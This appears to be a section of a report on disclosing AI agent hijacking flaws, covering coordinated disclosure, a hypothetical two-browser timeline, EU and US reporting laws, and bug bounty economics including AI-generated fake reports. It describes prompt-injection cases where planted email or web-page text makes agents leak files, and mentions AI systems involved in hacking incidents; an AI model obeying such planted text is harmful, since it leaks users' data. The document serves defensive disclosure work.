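Some evidence supports this. CyberInsider reports that Amazon did not publicly acknowledge the compromised release of Q until after 404 Media wrote about it. McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information, concluded that if the hacker wanted to see whether Amazon would own up, Amazon had failed the test. An Amazon spokesperson also described the episode as an attempt to exploit "a known issue", which could mean that the company knew about the weakness before the hacker used it, but could equally mean only that it knew by the time of the statement.

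The AI companies' own behavior is better evidence. Anthropic started reviewing its old test runs two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. Anthropic's earliest incident was about six months old by then, and its routine checks had missed it. A real accident at a competitor prompted the review, and a memo about a hypothetical accident probably wouldn't have done so as quickly.

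But this shows only that real harm gets attention, not that a contained demonstration would have failed. The Amazon hacker isn't known to have reported the weakness privately first, so nobody can say that Amazon ignored a report. Kraken says it fixed its flaw in 47 minutes after a report that described a $4 discrepancy. Amazon also responded to published research on its coding tools without anyone attacking its customers. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) is a security bulletin about prompt injection flaws that a researcher had described in blog posts. These are only a few cases, and companies that ignored a good report would rarely show up in the record, so live proof may sometimes be the only thing that works.

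Even then, the tester would be choosing to put other people at risk for a benefit that she alone judged worth the risk. She may also weaken her own case, because people tend to argue afterwards about her instead of the flaw. The Minnesota researchers wanted to show that Linux's review process could let faulty code through, but the dispute that followed was largely about their ethics.

If a company doesn't act on a tester's report, she can demonstrate the flaw more vividly without adding danger. She can offer to hijack an agent during a video call, using an account that the company has just created and filled with its own marker data. She can also ask for a few employees to volunteer their AI work assistants, so that the live test uses real accounts with everyone's consent. If the company still does nothing, she can take the contained proof to a government agency or, after a suitable delay,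 to the public.

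## Disclosure: who must be told about an agent flaw

A tester who has shown in a contained test that an agent can be hijacked has to decide whom to tell and how long to wait before publishing. Under coordinated disclosure, she tells the affected companies first and publishes after an agreed time or a fix. The wait lets the companies protect their users before criminals hear about the flaw, and the deadline gives the companies a reason to act quickly.

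The usual deadlines for publishing a flaw come from software security. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and software makers, normally publishes after 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. The 2024 safe harbor proposal also usually allows 90 days.

Most safe harbors and bounty programs depend on coordinated disclosure, because much of what a company gets in return for its promises is time to fix flaws privately. A tester who publishes a working attack the day she finds it will usually lose both the legal protection and the reward. Companies commit to less than testers do. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% gave outsiders no way to report a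 flaw. Of the 48 companies whose policies mentioned AI flaws, about two thirds gave a timetable for answering reports, and 56% had guidelines on disclosure.

### Flaws with several owners

Suppose an email with planted instructions gets an AI work assistant to send a contract to a stranger. The model followed the instructions, the product let it send the file without asking the user, and a third company's connector let it read every folder in the file store. Any of the three companies could have prevented the leak, so each has some excuse for leaving the fix to the others.

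A tester can narrow down the source of a flaw by changing one part at a time. She can give the same text to the model through its developer's interface, without the product around it. She can also try another product that uses the same model, or restrict the connector to a single folder. But she doesn't need to be certain of the source before reporting, and should tell every company that could stop the attack.

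The same attack may also work on rival products. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed, one template hijacked nine models. Telling all the makers doesn't guarantee a response. Piao and colleagues recall an earlier case in which researchers reported that invisible characters could fool several commercial language systems. The makers responded little, and most did not fix the problem at the time.

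Companies also disagree about whether to accept such reports. Piao and colleagues followed company policies up to August 2025 and found that prompt injection was in scope at ten companies and out of scope at four. One reason Meta gave for excluding some AI flaws was that they "cannot consistently be reproduced", which could rule out many hijacks. One company may therefore pay for a report that its competitor closes as invalid.

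### One form instead of many

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, proposes that testers file standard reports and follow common rules of engagement. Developers would offer legal safe harbors and run disclosure programs that accept many kinds of flaws, including those outside traditional security. Shared infrastructure would distribute each report to everyone the flaw might affect. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination center could do this with tags. For example, Meta would subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency would subscribe to those tagged as affecting cybersecurity.

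Several of the same people then built a form. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, public agencies and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations, some of whom tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found. The study identified five problems:

1. **Channels are hard to find and understand.** Many AI researchers did not know where to report. Only 3 of the 12 systems let them stay anonymous.
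2. **Scope is unclear.** Some systems take only security flaws and others only harm that has already happened, and they classify both differently.
3. **Forms ask for different things.** They have between 7 and 53 fields. Most ask for the model's name but not its exact version or how the tester reached it, which developers need to know.
4. **Reports rarely travel.** Eight systems had some process for coordinating with other organizations, but there was little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors.
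5. **Guidance on illegal material is scarce.** A person who reports that a model produced child sexual abuse images may commit a crime by keeping or sending the evidence.

The lack of sharing matters most for hijacking. CERT/CC and Anthropic accept anonymous reports, which matters to a tester who fears a lawsuit and to the banned tester in case 5.

The FLARE-AI form first asks whether harm has already happened, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops and directs the person reporting to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the answers to these yes-or-no questions determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are required, a compromise between testers, who wanted a short form, and companies, who wanted detail.

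The form then produces a file that both people and software can read. The tester can download it and send it herself, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. If she has named a model, the system suggests that model's developer and other relevant organizations. It sends the report to the recipients she selects, through their software interfaces or by email.

This spares a tester from filling in the same form five times, but it doesn't solve the problem of timing. She can state when she intends to publish, but the form can't make the recipients keep quiet until then. Each extra recipient could also leak the flaw before it is fixed. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collections of flaw reports would attract attackers, and their system doesn't store reports by default. They leave the question of whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes to future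 research.

### A hijack of two browsers

An invented example shows how disclosure could work when a flaw affects more than one company's product. Alder makes a browsing agent that runs on its own model, and Birch makes a competing one that runs on a model licensed from Cedar. A tester hides instructions on her own web page that tell an agent to send her marker file to another site. She runs each agent 100 times on her own accounts. Alder's agent sends the file in 30 runs and Birch's in 12. Cedar's model also follows the instructions when she tests it without Birch's browser.

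| Day | What happens | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | She reports to Alder, Birch and Cedar at the same time and copies in CERT/CC. | Each company gets the attack text and its own results, but not its competitor's. |
| 7 | Alder and Cedar reproduce the hijack. Birch calls it expected behavior, so CERT/CC contacts Birch's security staff. It also asks other browser makers to test their agents. | Everything |
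| 25 | Alder's agent starts asking the user before it sends a file to a new site. | The reason for the change, which would alert attackers to Birch's browser |
| 50 | Cedar retrains its model and Birch adds a filter. In new tests, Alder's agent never sends the file and Birch's sends it once. With reworded text, Birch's sends it nine times. | The new wording, which she gives only to Birch, Cedar and CERT/CC |
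| 90 | She publishes the names of the products, the dates, the success rates and advice for users. | Both versions of the attack text |
| 120 | Birch's agent also asks the user first, and resists both versions. She publishes them. | Nothing |

She reports to all three companies on the same day partly because of their terms. If Alder's policy resembles Anthropic's, she can't tell Birch about Alder's flaw without permission. She sends each company a separate report with only its own results, to stay within that rule as far as possible. She should still read every policy before she sends anything.

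The retest on day 50 is essential, because Birch's filter had mostly learned to recognize one piece of text. Even Alder's perfect result doesn't prove that the attack never works, because an attack that fails 100 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as about 3%.

Her hardest decision is whether to publish on day 90, while Birch's users are still exposed. She publishes because they can protect themselves by not letting the agent browse while it is logged in to their accounts, but only if they know about the flaw. Withholding the text makes the attack somewhat harder to copy. If Alder had found on day 10 that criminals were already using the same trick on its customers, secrecy would have protected very little, and all three companies should have warned their users immediately.

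She does not tell banks and shops in advance, because they can't fix either browser. She would tell a bank in advance if the attack relied on a weakness in that bank's payment page.

### Publication and secrecy

The best-known evidence that publication speeds up fixes comes from ordinary software. In a 2010 study, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang found that once a flaw became public, the chance of the vendor releasing a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times. This is good evidence that publicity prompts companies to act, but it is weaker evidence about agents, because a quick fix to an agent may block only the published wording.

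A hijack is also easier to copy than a memory error. Turning a short description of a memory error into a working attack takes skill, but a hijack is written in plain language, so someone may be able to write a new version from a one-sentence summary. When a fix is partial, attackers can learn from the publication where to keep trying. Nobody seems to have measured how often criminals copy published hijacks, so a tester has to judge this risk case by case. She can usually publish what the attack achieved well before she publishes its wording.

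Most agents run at least partly on the company's servers, and a fix made there reaches everyone at once. Testers therefore have much less reason to keep quiet after a patch to give users time to install it. Hosted products also change without any visible version number, and outsiders may be unable to reproduce a flaw afterwards. If the tester never publishes, the public may never learn that the flaw existed or how long it lasted.

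This is why critics object to nondisclosure terms, which they say let companies hide flaws. Examples include Anthropic's open-ended control over publication and the nondisclosure agreement for OpenAI's biological risk bounty. Piao and colleagues found ten companies with private programs whose scope only invited researchers could see. None of this shows that a company has hidden a flaw, though outsiders would not know about a flaw that had been hidden successfully. But secrecy is much harder to justify for a hijack of a released browser a year after the report than for a biological risk or an unreleased product.

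A fixed limit with narrow exceptions would address most of the complaint. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets such a limit. Companies that sign may not delay or block publication by independent outside evaluators for more than 30 business days, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing the findings would materially increase a large-scale risk. That is about six weeks, much less than the 90 days researchers proposed, and it may be too short for a company that has to retrain a model.

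Signatories also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators if they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. Technical retaliation presumably includes closing an account, so this goes further than most companies' own safe harbors. But signing is voluntary. The promise appears in a passage about evaluators whom companies admit under published criteria to study large-scale risks, so a tester they haven't admitted who hijacks a shopping agent probably can't rely on it.

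### Legal duties to receive and report flaws

The broadest duty now in force comes from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Since September 11, 2026, makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, and within a month for a severe incident. Companies file through a single platform, and the national response team that receives the notice normally shares it with its counterparts wherever the product is sold.

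A tester's private report doesn't usually trigger this duty. The duty covers flaws that a malicious actor has exploited, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. TechTarget notes that it excludes flaws patched before anyone exploits them. In the browser example, Alder would have to notify the authorities only if it found real attacks. In case 3, where a public forum comment hijacked strangers' agents, a company that saw the comment might not be able to tell the tester from a criminal and could report her experiment as an attack. The notices go to public authorities, so a competitor with the same flaw may still not be told about it.

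The EU's AI Act also requires providers of the most advanced models to track and report serious incidents, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Under the code of practice, a signatory agrees to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and to tell outsiders about any direct channels for reporting incidents. Separate obligations for high-risk AI systems will take effect later. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

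The United States has no general federal law of this kind for AI companies. *FLARE-AI*, by Longpre and colleagues, notes that civilian federal agencies and federal IT contractors must have disclosure policies. An AI company outside these groups can ignore a tester's email without breaking any comparable rule.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and lets the public report them too. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), says an incident must involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, so an agent that mails a user's files to a stranger would not qualify. Pho (2026), in *California’s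 first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack either. New York and Illinois have also enacted incident reporting for advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

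## Bug bounties: what the studies of existing programs show

Few laws require a company to answer a tester's report, and none discussed so far requires it to pay the tester. Companies that pay usually do so through a bug bounty program. Researchers have studied these programs for more than a decade, nearly always in ordinary software. Their results are the best guide to how much more testing a company gets when it offers more money.

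### How a program works

The company first publishes a scope, which lists the products it wants people to test and the kinds of flaw it will pay for. Google's program, which has run since 2010, in principle covers any Google web service that handles "reasonably sensitive user data". GitHub also lists findings it won't pay for, such as missing security settings that nobody has shown how to exploit.

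A reward table then sets the maximum payment. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), written by six Google employees, describes the company's system. The maximum depends on what an attacker could do with the flaw and on how sensitive the affected product is. Reviewers pay less if the attack works only under narrow conditions, and more if the report is unusually good.

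Security engineers triage each report by validity and severity, then pass any real problem to the team that owns the product. Most reports contain nothing that a product team needs to fix. Others are duplicates, and programs usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. A hunter can spend three weeks on a flaw and earn nothing because someone else reported it the day before. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, point out that slow repairs make duplicates more likely, since they leave more time for other people to find the same flaw.

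Most bug bounty hunters work part time, and a few are very successful. Dark Reading's *You Break It, They Buy It* reported an older survey of nearly 1,700 people on HackerOne, in which about 3% earned $100,000 or more a year. According to Sridhar and Ng, the top 7% of hunters submitted nearly 40% of the valid reports.

Many programs are private, open only to hunters the company invites. On HackerOne, public programs attracted 3.5 times as many hunters as private ones but roughly ten times as many invalid reports. Most companies there start with a private program and open it to the public later if they like the results.

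### Alternatives to a bounty

A company can run a disclosure program, which accepts reports of flaws without paying for them. The program tells people where to send reports and usually promises not to sue them. In a HackerOne survey that Sridhar and Ng cite, nearly a quarter of 1,698 leading bug hunters said they had kept a flaw to themselves because the company had no such policy and they feared liability. HackerOne sells these programs, so it had an interest in that result. But if the figure is even roughly right, legal protection brings in some reports that a company would otherwise never see, without the company having to pay rewards.

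Hired testers get paid for their time whether or not they find anything, and their client learns what they checked. A company that offers a bounty doesn't get that information. If nobody reports a flaw in its login page, the page may be sound, or nobody may have tested it.

There is also a market for undisclosed exploits, in which brokers buy working attacks and the product's maker never hears about the flaw. Wang and colleagues write that brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounty programs, but only for a narrow set of flaws. A company can't realistically outbid brokers for those, but it doesn't have to compete with them for most flaws. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, a summary of modeling work with researchers from MIT and Harvard, concludes that price alone doesn't control this market. In the model, paying for better tools to find flaws was a more efficient way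 to reduce attackers' stock of flaws.

Bug hunters could also sell flaws to criminals. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, has suggested that hunters report a flaw when the reward for reporting it exceeds what they could make by misusing it. By that reasoning, banks should receive fewer reports than social networks, because their flaws are easier to turn into money. Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about two fewer valid reports a month than companies outside the sectors the study singled out. However, the estimate is uncertain, and banks may simply have better security.

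### What programs find and what they cost

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner made the first detailed study in 2013, using about three years of records for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Chrome had paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws and Firefox about $570,000 for 190. Firefox paid a flat $3,000 per flaw, while Chrome usually paid much less but offered large prizes for exceptional work. Bounty hunters reported 28% of the flaws that Chrome fixed and announced in that period, and 24% of Firefox's.

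Each program thus cost about $190,000 a year, which the three researchers judged to compare well with hiring full-time security staff. Chrome also got more than twice as many flaws as Firefox for the same money. This may be evidence for combining large prizes with small ordinary payments, but it isn't conclusive because the two browsers have different code and different bug hunters.

Walshe and Simpson (2020) studied public programs on HackerOne and its competitor Bugcrowd. As Sridhar and Ng summarize it, the average program paid out $85,000 a year, less than the cost of two software engineers in Britain, and uncovered 156 distinct flaws. That comes to about $545 a flaw. But the $85,000 excludes the platform's fees, the cost of managing the program and the staff time spent sifting reports. A company that receives mostly invalid reports may well spend more on sifting than on rewards.

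### Fewer reports as programs age

Bug hunters find the easy flaws first. Zhao, Grossklags and Liu (2015) studied HackerOne and Wooyun, a Chinese platform that has since closed, and found that many programs received fewer reports over time. They also found that programs with higher expected rewards received more reports, a correlation that *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs* (2017) describes as significant. The correlation can't show how many more reports a program would receive if it raised its rewards, because companies that pay well differ from others in many ways.

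Maillart and co-authors (2017) used HackerOne's public data to examine why hunters lose interest in a program. A hunter's chance of finding another flaw in the same program fell so quickly that the company could hardly make up for it with higher rewards. Hunters therefore had good reason to move to newly launched programs, where easy flaws remained. The number of flaws found rose more than proportionally with the number of hunters, presumably because different people notice different things, so companies gain from attracting many hunters.

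Sridhar and Ng found that a program older than three quarters of the others received about 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than one older than only a quarter. That is a large difference, given that the median program received four. Reports would probably fall less with age at a company that keeps adding new products to the scope.

Sridhar and Ng disagree with Maillart and co-authors about whether new programs take reports away from existing ones. The 2017 study by Maillart and co-authors found that they do, but companies may also start programs because they see others doing well, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. Sridhar and Ng tried to correct for this using the number of data breaches made public in the previous nine months. News of breaches should push companies to start programs without directly changing what hunters find elsewhere. With this correction, they found no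 significant effect of new programs on old ones. However, a famous breach might also send hunters looking for the same flaw at other companies, which would weaken the correction. The platform was also still recruiting hunters quickly during the study period, so the result may not hold once recruitment slows.

### What doubling a reward buys

Economists use the price elasticity of supply to measure how strongly sellers respond to price. For a bounty program, it is the percentage change in valid reports divided by the percentage change in the reward. If a company doubles its rewards, a rise of 100%, and gets 20% more valid reports, the elasticity is 0.2. An elasticity above 1 means reports grow faster than rewards.

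Sridhar and Ng published the first estimate. Ng worked at HackerOne, and they used its records of more than 50,000 valid reports from August 2014 to January 2020. They compared programs month by month, allowing for differences in age, industry, revenue, fame and speed of repair, and estimated an elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2 for a typical program.

A program at the medians in their data pays $367 per flaw and gets four valid reports a month. Under their main regression, doubling the reward would add about 0.55 reports a month. The monthly bill would rise from about $1,470 to $3,340, because the company would also pay double for the four reports it would have received anyway. Each additional report would therefore cost about $3,400, more than nine times the old reward.

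Sridhar and Ng think the true elasticity is probably higher than their estimate, because they had no measure of severity. Severe flaws are rarer and earn more, so months with high average payments may also have fewer reports. They also corrected for two-way causation in the number of new programs and the speed of repairs, but not in the reward. If companies raise rewards when reports decline, rewards will look less effective than they are.

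Wang and colleagues studied something closer to an experiment. In July 2024, Google raised its main program's rewards, which had barely changed since 2013. The maximum for a flaw in the most sensitive products went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least sensitive stayed the same. They compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using 957 flaws reported by 487 people.

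| Flaws | Per month before | Per month after | Average payment before | Average payment after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| In the most sensitive products | 0.33 | 3.33 | $7,417 | $16,626 | 7.2 (2.2 to 32) |
| In reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 5.7 | $5,064 | $11,567 | 2.2 (0.7 to 9.0) |

On these estimates, doubling the average payment brings about 21% more flaws overall. For the most sensitive products, an elasticity of 7.2 would mean more than eight times as many. That second figure is too uncertain to plan a budget around, because the monthly rates work out to only six such flaws in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after, and the interval runs from 2 to 32. Still, the increase is too large to be explained by chance alone.

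The answer depends on what "severe" means. A product's sensitivity describes what the attacker has got into, while a flaw's severity describes how bad the attack itself is. The elasticity for flaws that reviewers rated high or critical in severity was only 0.26, little more than for flaws in general. Google seems to have bought attention for its most important products rather than reports of worse flaws across all its products.

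If the higher rewards caused the whole increase in reported flaws, Google paid about $17,600 for each additional flaw in its most sensitive products, close to the new average payment for a flaw in those products. Across the program, it paid about $11,500 for each additional flaw, compared with $1,500 per flaw before the raise. Raising rewards for the most sensitive products looks like good value, but raising them across the board mostly means paying more for the same reports.

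The overall increase calls for caution because Google started a separate program for its cloud products, with its own publicity, in October 2024. When Wang and colleagues excluded cloud flaws, the total no longer rose, though the number in the most sensitive products still did. They also found that the average payment rose by 76% in two Google programs that had kept their reward tables, so average payments can change a lot without any change in policy.

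It is also unclear how much of Google's gain was a net gain across the industry. The raise didn't bring in many more new hunters than usual, but it did bring in a few very productive ones. No other large program that Wang and colleagues knew of raised its rewards at the time. If the newcomers would otherwise have tested another company's products, that company's users may have lost some of what Google's users gained. An industry-wide raise would then achieve less than Google's did.

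### What hunters want

For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bug hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the items, and interviewed 24. Hunters considered rewards and the chance to learn the most important benefits, while reputation was among their weakest motives. Scope was the main factor that distinguished one program from another for them. The worst problems were companies that didn't reply and disputes over what a report was worth.

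This seems to contradict Sridhar and Ng, who concluded from the low elasticity that hunters care largely about things other than money, such as experience and reputation. But the elasticity could be low even if hunters worked purely for money, because flaws are hard to find and a hunter may be unable to find twice as many for twice the pay.

Wang and colleagues offer a better explanation by dividing hunters into two groups. Incidental hunters, who are the majority, come across a flaw while using a product and need only enough money to make writing a report worth the trouble. Professionals choose where to work, and higher rewards can attract them to a harder target. HackerOne's program managers similarly told Sridhar and Ng that newcomers hardly respond to price but the best hunters do.

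The survey has the usual weakness that people who had already given up on bounties were unlikely to answer it. Still, it suggests that companies can keep good hunters more cheaply than by raising every reward. Answering promptly and explaining how a reviewer set the reward would address the complaints that hunters rated most serious.

### Whether users become safer

Nearly all these studies count valid reports, which does not measure security because nobody can count unreported flaws. When reports to an old program decline, the product may have become safer, or the hunters may have lost interest and left the difficult flaws for criminals to find.

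Companies also decide for themselves whether to run a program. Those that do may have better security teams than other companies, or may be recovering from a recent breach. Sridhar and Ng's data include only programs that began as private ones, paid cash and used HackerOne's management service. Their results may not apply to a company that started a bounty because a law required it to and has nobody free to fix what people report.

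A bounty also adds little if the company's own staff would soon have found the same flaw. Wang and colleagues call whether staff would have done so a major open question about their results. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) comes closest to answering it, again for Chrome's underlying code and Firefox. It estimated how hard each flaw was to find from how often a second person found it independently. If flaws often turn up twice, attackers are likely to find them too, and fixing them protects people. The study concluded that finding and patching flaws makes attackers' work harder.

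It also compared the flaws that outside hunters, internal teams and attackers had found, and these differed significantly across the three groups. This partly supports bounties, because outsiders were catching flaws that staff missed. But hunters were not concentrating on the kinds of flaw attackers use, which a company could correct by adjusting its reward table.

Even this study didn't measure whether fewer users got hacked. A large company could come closer to measuring this by choosing at random which of its products get higher rewards, then comparing later attacks on those products with attacks on the rest. Attacks are rare and companies often miss them, so the experiment would need many products and several years.

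### The cost of invalid reports

Bug bounty programs attracted worthless reports long before people used AI to write them. Suppose a hunter has a list of 100 possible flaws, of which five are real and worth $500 each. She can send in the whole list and earn $2,500 for an afternoon's work, or spend an hour checking each item first and earn the same $2,500 for 100 hours of work. Unless the company penalizes bad reports, she has every reason to leave the checking to the company.

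Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags modeled this mismatch in 2016. They attributed invalid reports to how programs divide the work as well as to incompetent hunters. They compared existing ways to make hunters check more carefully and proposed a new one that lets each hunter choose how much checking to do.

The records of curl show how invalid reports can affect a small team. curl is a free program for transferring data, and its developers estimate that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has described its bounty program in a series of blog posts, including *The pressure*. By early 2024, the bounty program had received 415 reports. Of these, 64 were real security flaws, 77 were ordinary bugs or similar, and the other two thirds were neither. Stenberg didn't think this was a serious problem, because the bad reports were easy to recognize.

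AI made bad reports look good. One report from December 2023 described a memory error in neat English and included a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times, found no error, and questioned the reporter repeatedly before closing the case that afternoon. In 2025, the share of reports that identified real flaws fell from above 15% to below 5%.

In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each. If a report takes three hours of work in all, the team spends 20 hours per real flaw when 15% of reports are real, and 60 hours when 5% are. None of the published figures for a bounty's cost per flaw include this time.

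curl tried milder measures first. According to LWN, Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, who could open new accounts the next day, and he mocked them in public, which helped a little. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying for reports. The bounty had paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, about $1,150 each.

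### What happened when curl stopped paying

Stenberg expected that ending the rewards would remove the incentive to report invented flaws. Reports did fall for a few weeks, though curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. It returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards. By April, he wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all of them showed signs of AI, and 15% to 16% described real flaws, as high a rate as before the trouble began.

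Better AI tools probably explain most of the improvement in quality. The tools were improving quickly in those months, and developers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend. Ending the bounty may also have driven away the people who sent in rubbish, but nobody can separate the two effects because they came within weeks of each other.

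More people report flaws in curl now, without a reward, than ever did when it paid bounties, so a reward is clearly not necessary to attract reports when finding flaws takes little effort. Offering a reward wasn't enough to cause a surge in reports either. According to HackerOne's figures, reports to other open-source programs that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply.

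Good reports have proved exhausting too. Stenberg later wrote that curl was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that he spent almost all his time on them. A real report takes more work than a false one, which can simply be closed, because it requires a patch, a public notice and a release. All the flaws found in curl in the last few years have been of low or medium severity. Companies whose products depend on this work pay the team nothing for it unless they choose to buy support.

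### How larger programs responded in 2026

GitHub kept its bounty but now pays different rates to different people. It had first tightened its rules, requiring a working demonstration with every report and giving branded merchandise instead of cash for findings that led to a fix but posed no significant risk. It allowed the use of AI if a person had checked the result. Reports kept accumulating, and GitHub (2026) then announced a new system for all reports submitted from July 27.

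| Severity | Public program | Invitation-only program |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub cut its public bug bounty rewards by at least half at every severity level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical flaw had previously earned anyone $20,000 to $30,000 or more. Hunters now qualify for the higher rates in the VIP tier with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Newcomers can send up to four reports before they have to meet a quality score that HackerOne calculates from their record.

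The research on elasticity supports part of this plan. If casual hunters hardly respond to price and professionals do, a company can pay the first group less and the second more. But Google's raise worked partly by attracting a few excellent newcomers, and GitHub now offers a newcomer a third of what an established hunter gets for the same critical flaw. That one report also admits the newcomer to the better program, which partly offsets the pay cut for someone who plans to stay, but not for an outsider with a single brilliant finding.

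*Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (CSO Online, 2026) reported in March that Google's bug bounty program for open-source software, meaning code that anyone may read and reuse, would require stronger proof for some reports. Reviewers had complained about flaws that AI had invented and others that hardly mattered. Even so, on October 1 the program stopped accepting reports of flaws in the software itself because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to Google, as quoted in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026).

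The freeze is narrower than some headlines suggested. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) explains that the program still takes reports about its supply chain, the systems through which code reaches users, and that Google's other bounties remain open. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. It also suggested that people use a separate scheme, which pays for security improvements to its open-source projects and has participants do some of the repair work themselves. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) notes that the timing was awkward because Google had spent much of the year praising AI for finding flaws.

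The freeze also affects research. Wang and colleagues used the open-source program as one of their two comparison programs because its rewards had stayed the same. Anyone who repeats their study with 2026 data will have trouble finding a comparison program that AI hasn't affected.

Elsewhere, Google changed its rewards instead of ending programs. SecurityWeek reported that Google had cut individual payments for Chrome, while still offering up to $250,000 for a complete attack on the browser. It raised rewards for Android and expected to pay more in total than the record $17.1 million of 2025. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes Google as wanting reports to contain "only a reproducer and the necessary artifacts". A reproducer is a file or script that triggers the flaw. An engineer can run one in minutes but may need a morning to disprove ten pages of plausible explanation.

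*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) interprets such changes as a market setting new prices. AI has made possible flaws easy to find, so programs have reason to pay less for unconfirmed flaws and more for reports that reduce the work of confirming and repairing them. The paper also recommends that anyone who searches for flaws with AI publish how many reports they sent and how many hours went into assessing them. If bounty programs published the same figures, outsiders could then work out the full cost of a valid report.

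The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards for years, paused new submissions. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty. Даже Intel перестала платить за найденные уязвимости*, reported that Intel had stopped paying for flaws, though a critical one could recently have earned $100,000. By contrast, Pogorelec reported that OpenAI raised its top reward in November to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings. Google's experience in 2024 suggests that a higher top reward can attract skilled hunters, but OpenAI will have to pick out their reports from all the others it receives.

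## Bounties and contests for agent hijacking

OpenAI pays up to $172,000 for security flaws in general, but it covers agent hijacking under a separate Safety Bug Bounty. When that program opened in March 2026, the technology reporter Tom Quinn put the maximum reward for flaws in agent products at $7,500. The gap may exist partly because hijacks don't fit well into an ordinary reward table. Companies also sponsor contests that pay prizes for attacks.

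### What companies pay for

A report qualifies for OpenAI's safety bounty if an attacker's text can hijack a victim's agent and make it take a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. The attack has to work at least 50% of the time. OpenAI also accepts reports of an agent that takes forbidden actions at scale on OpenAI's website, or that causes some other plausible and material harm. It won't pay for a jailbreak that only makes a model use rude language or repeat what a search engine would find.

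Some jailbreak bounties pay far more than hijacking bounties, though. In 2026, OpenAI doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak (one method that defeats the safeguards across a whole set of dangerous questions) to $50,000 in its biological risk program, which people have to apply to join. That is nearly seven times the maximum Quinn reported for agent products.

OpenAI's security bounty has grown since it opened in 2023, when Fortune (2023) reported that most early payments were between $200 and $300. In March 2025, OpenAI raised the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000. On November 2, 2026, it announced further improvements to the bounty alongside a new round of internal security testing. According to Pogorelec, the maximum before bonuses is still $100,000, so the new record figure comes entirely from bonuses. The larger change is below the maximum, where the midpoints of the payment ranges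 for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. An ordinary critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses.

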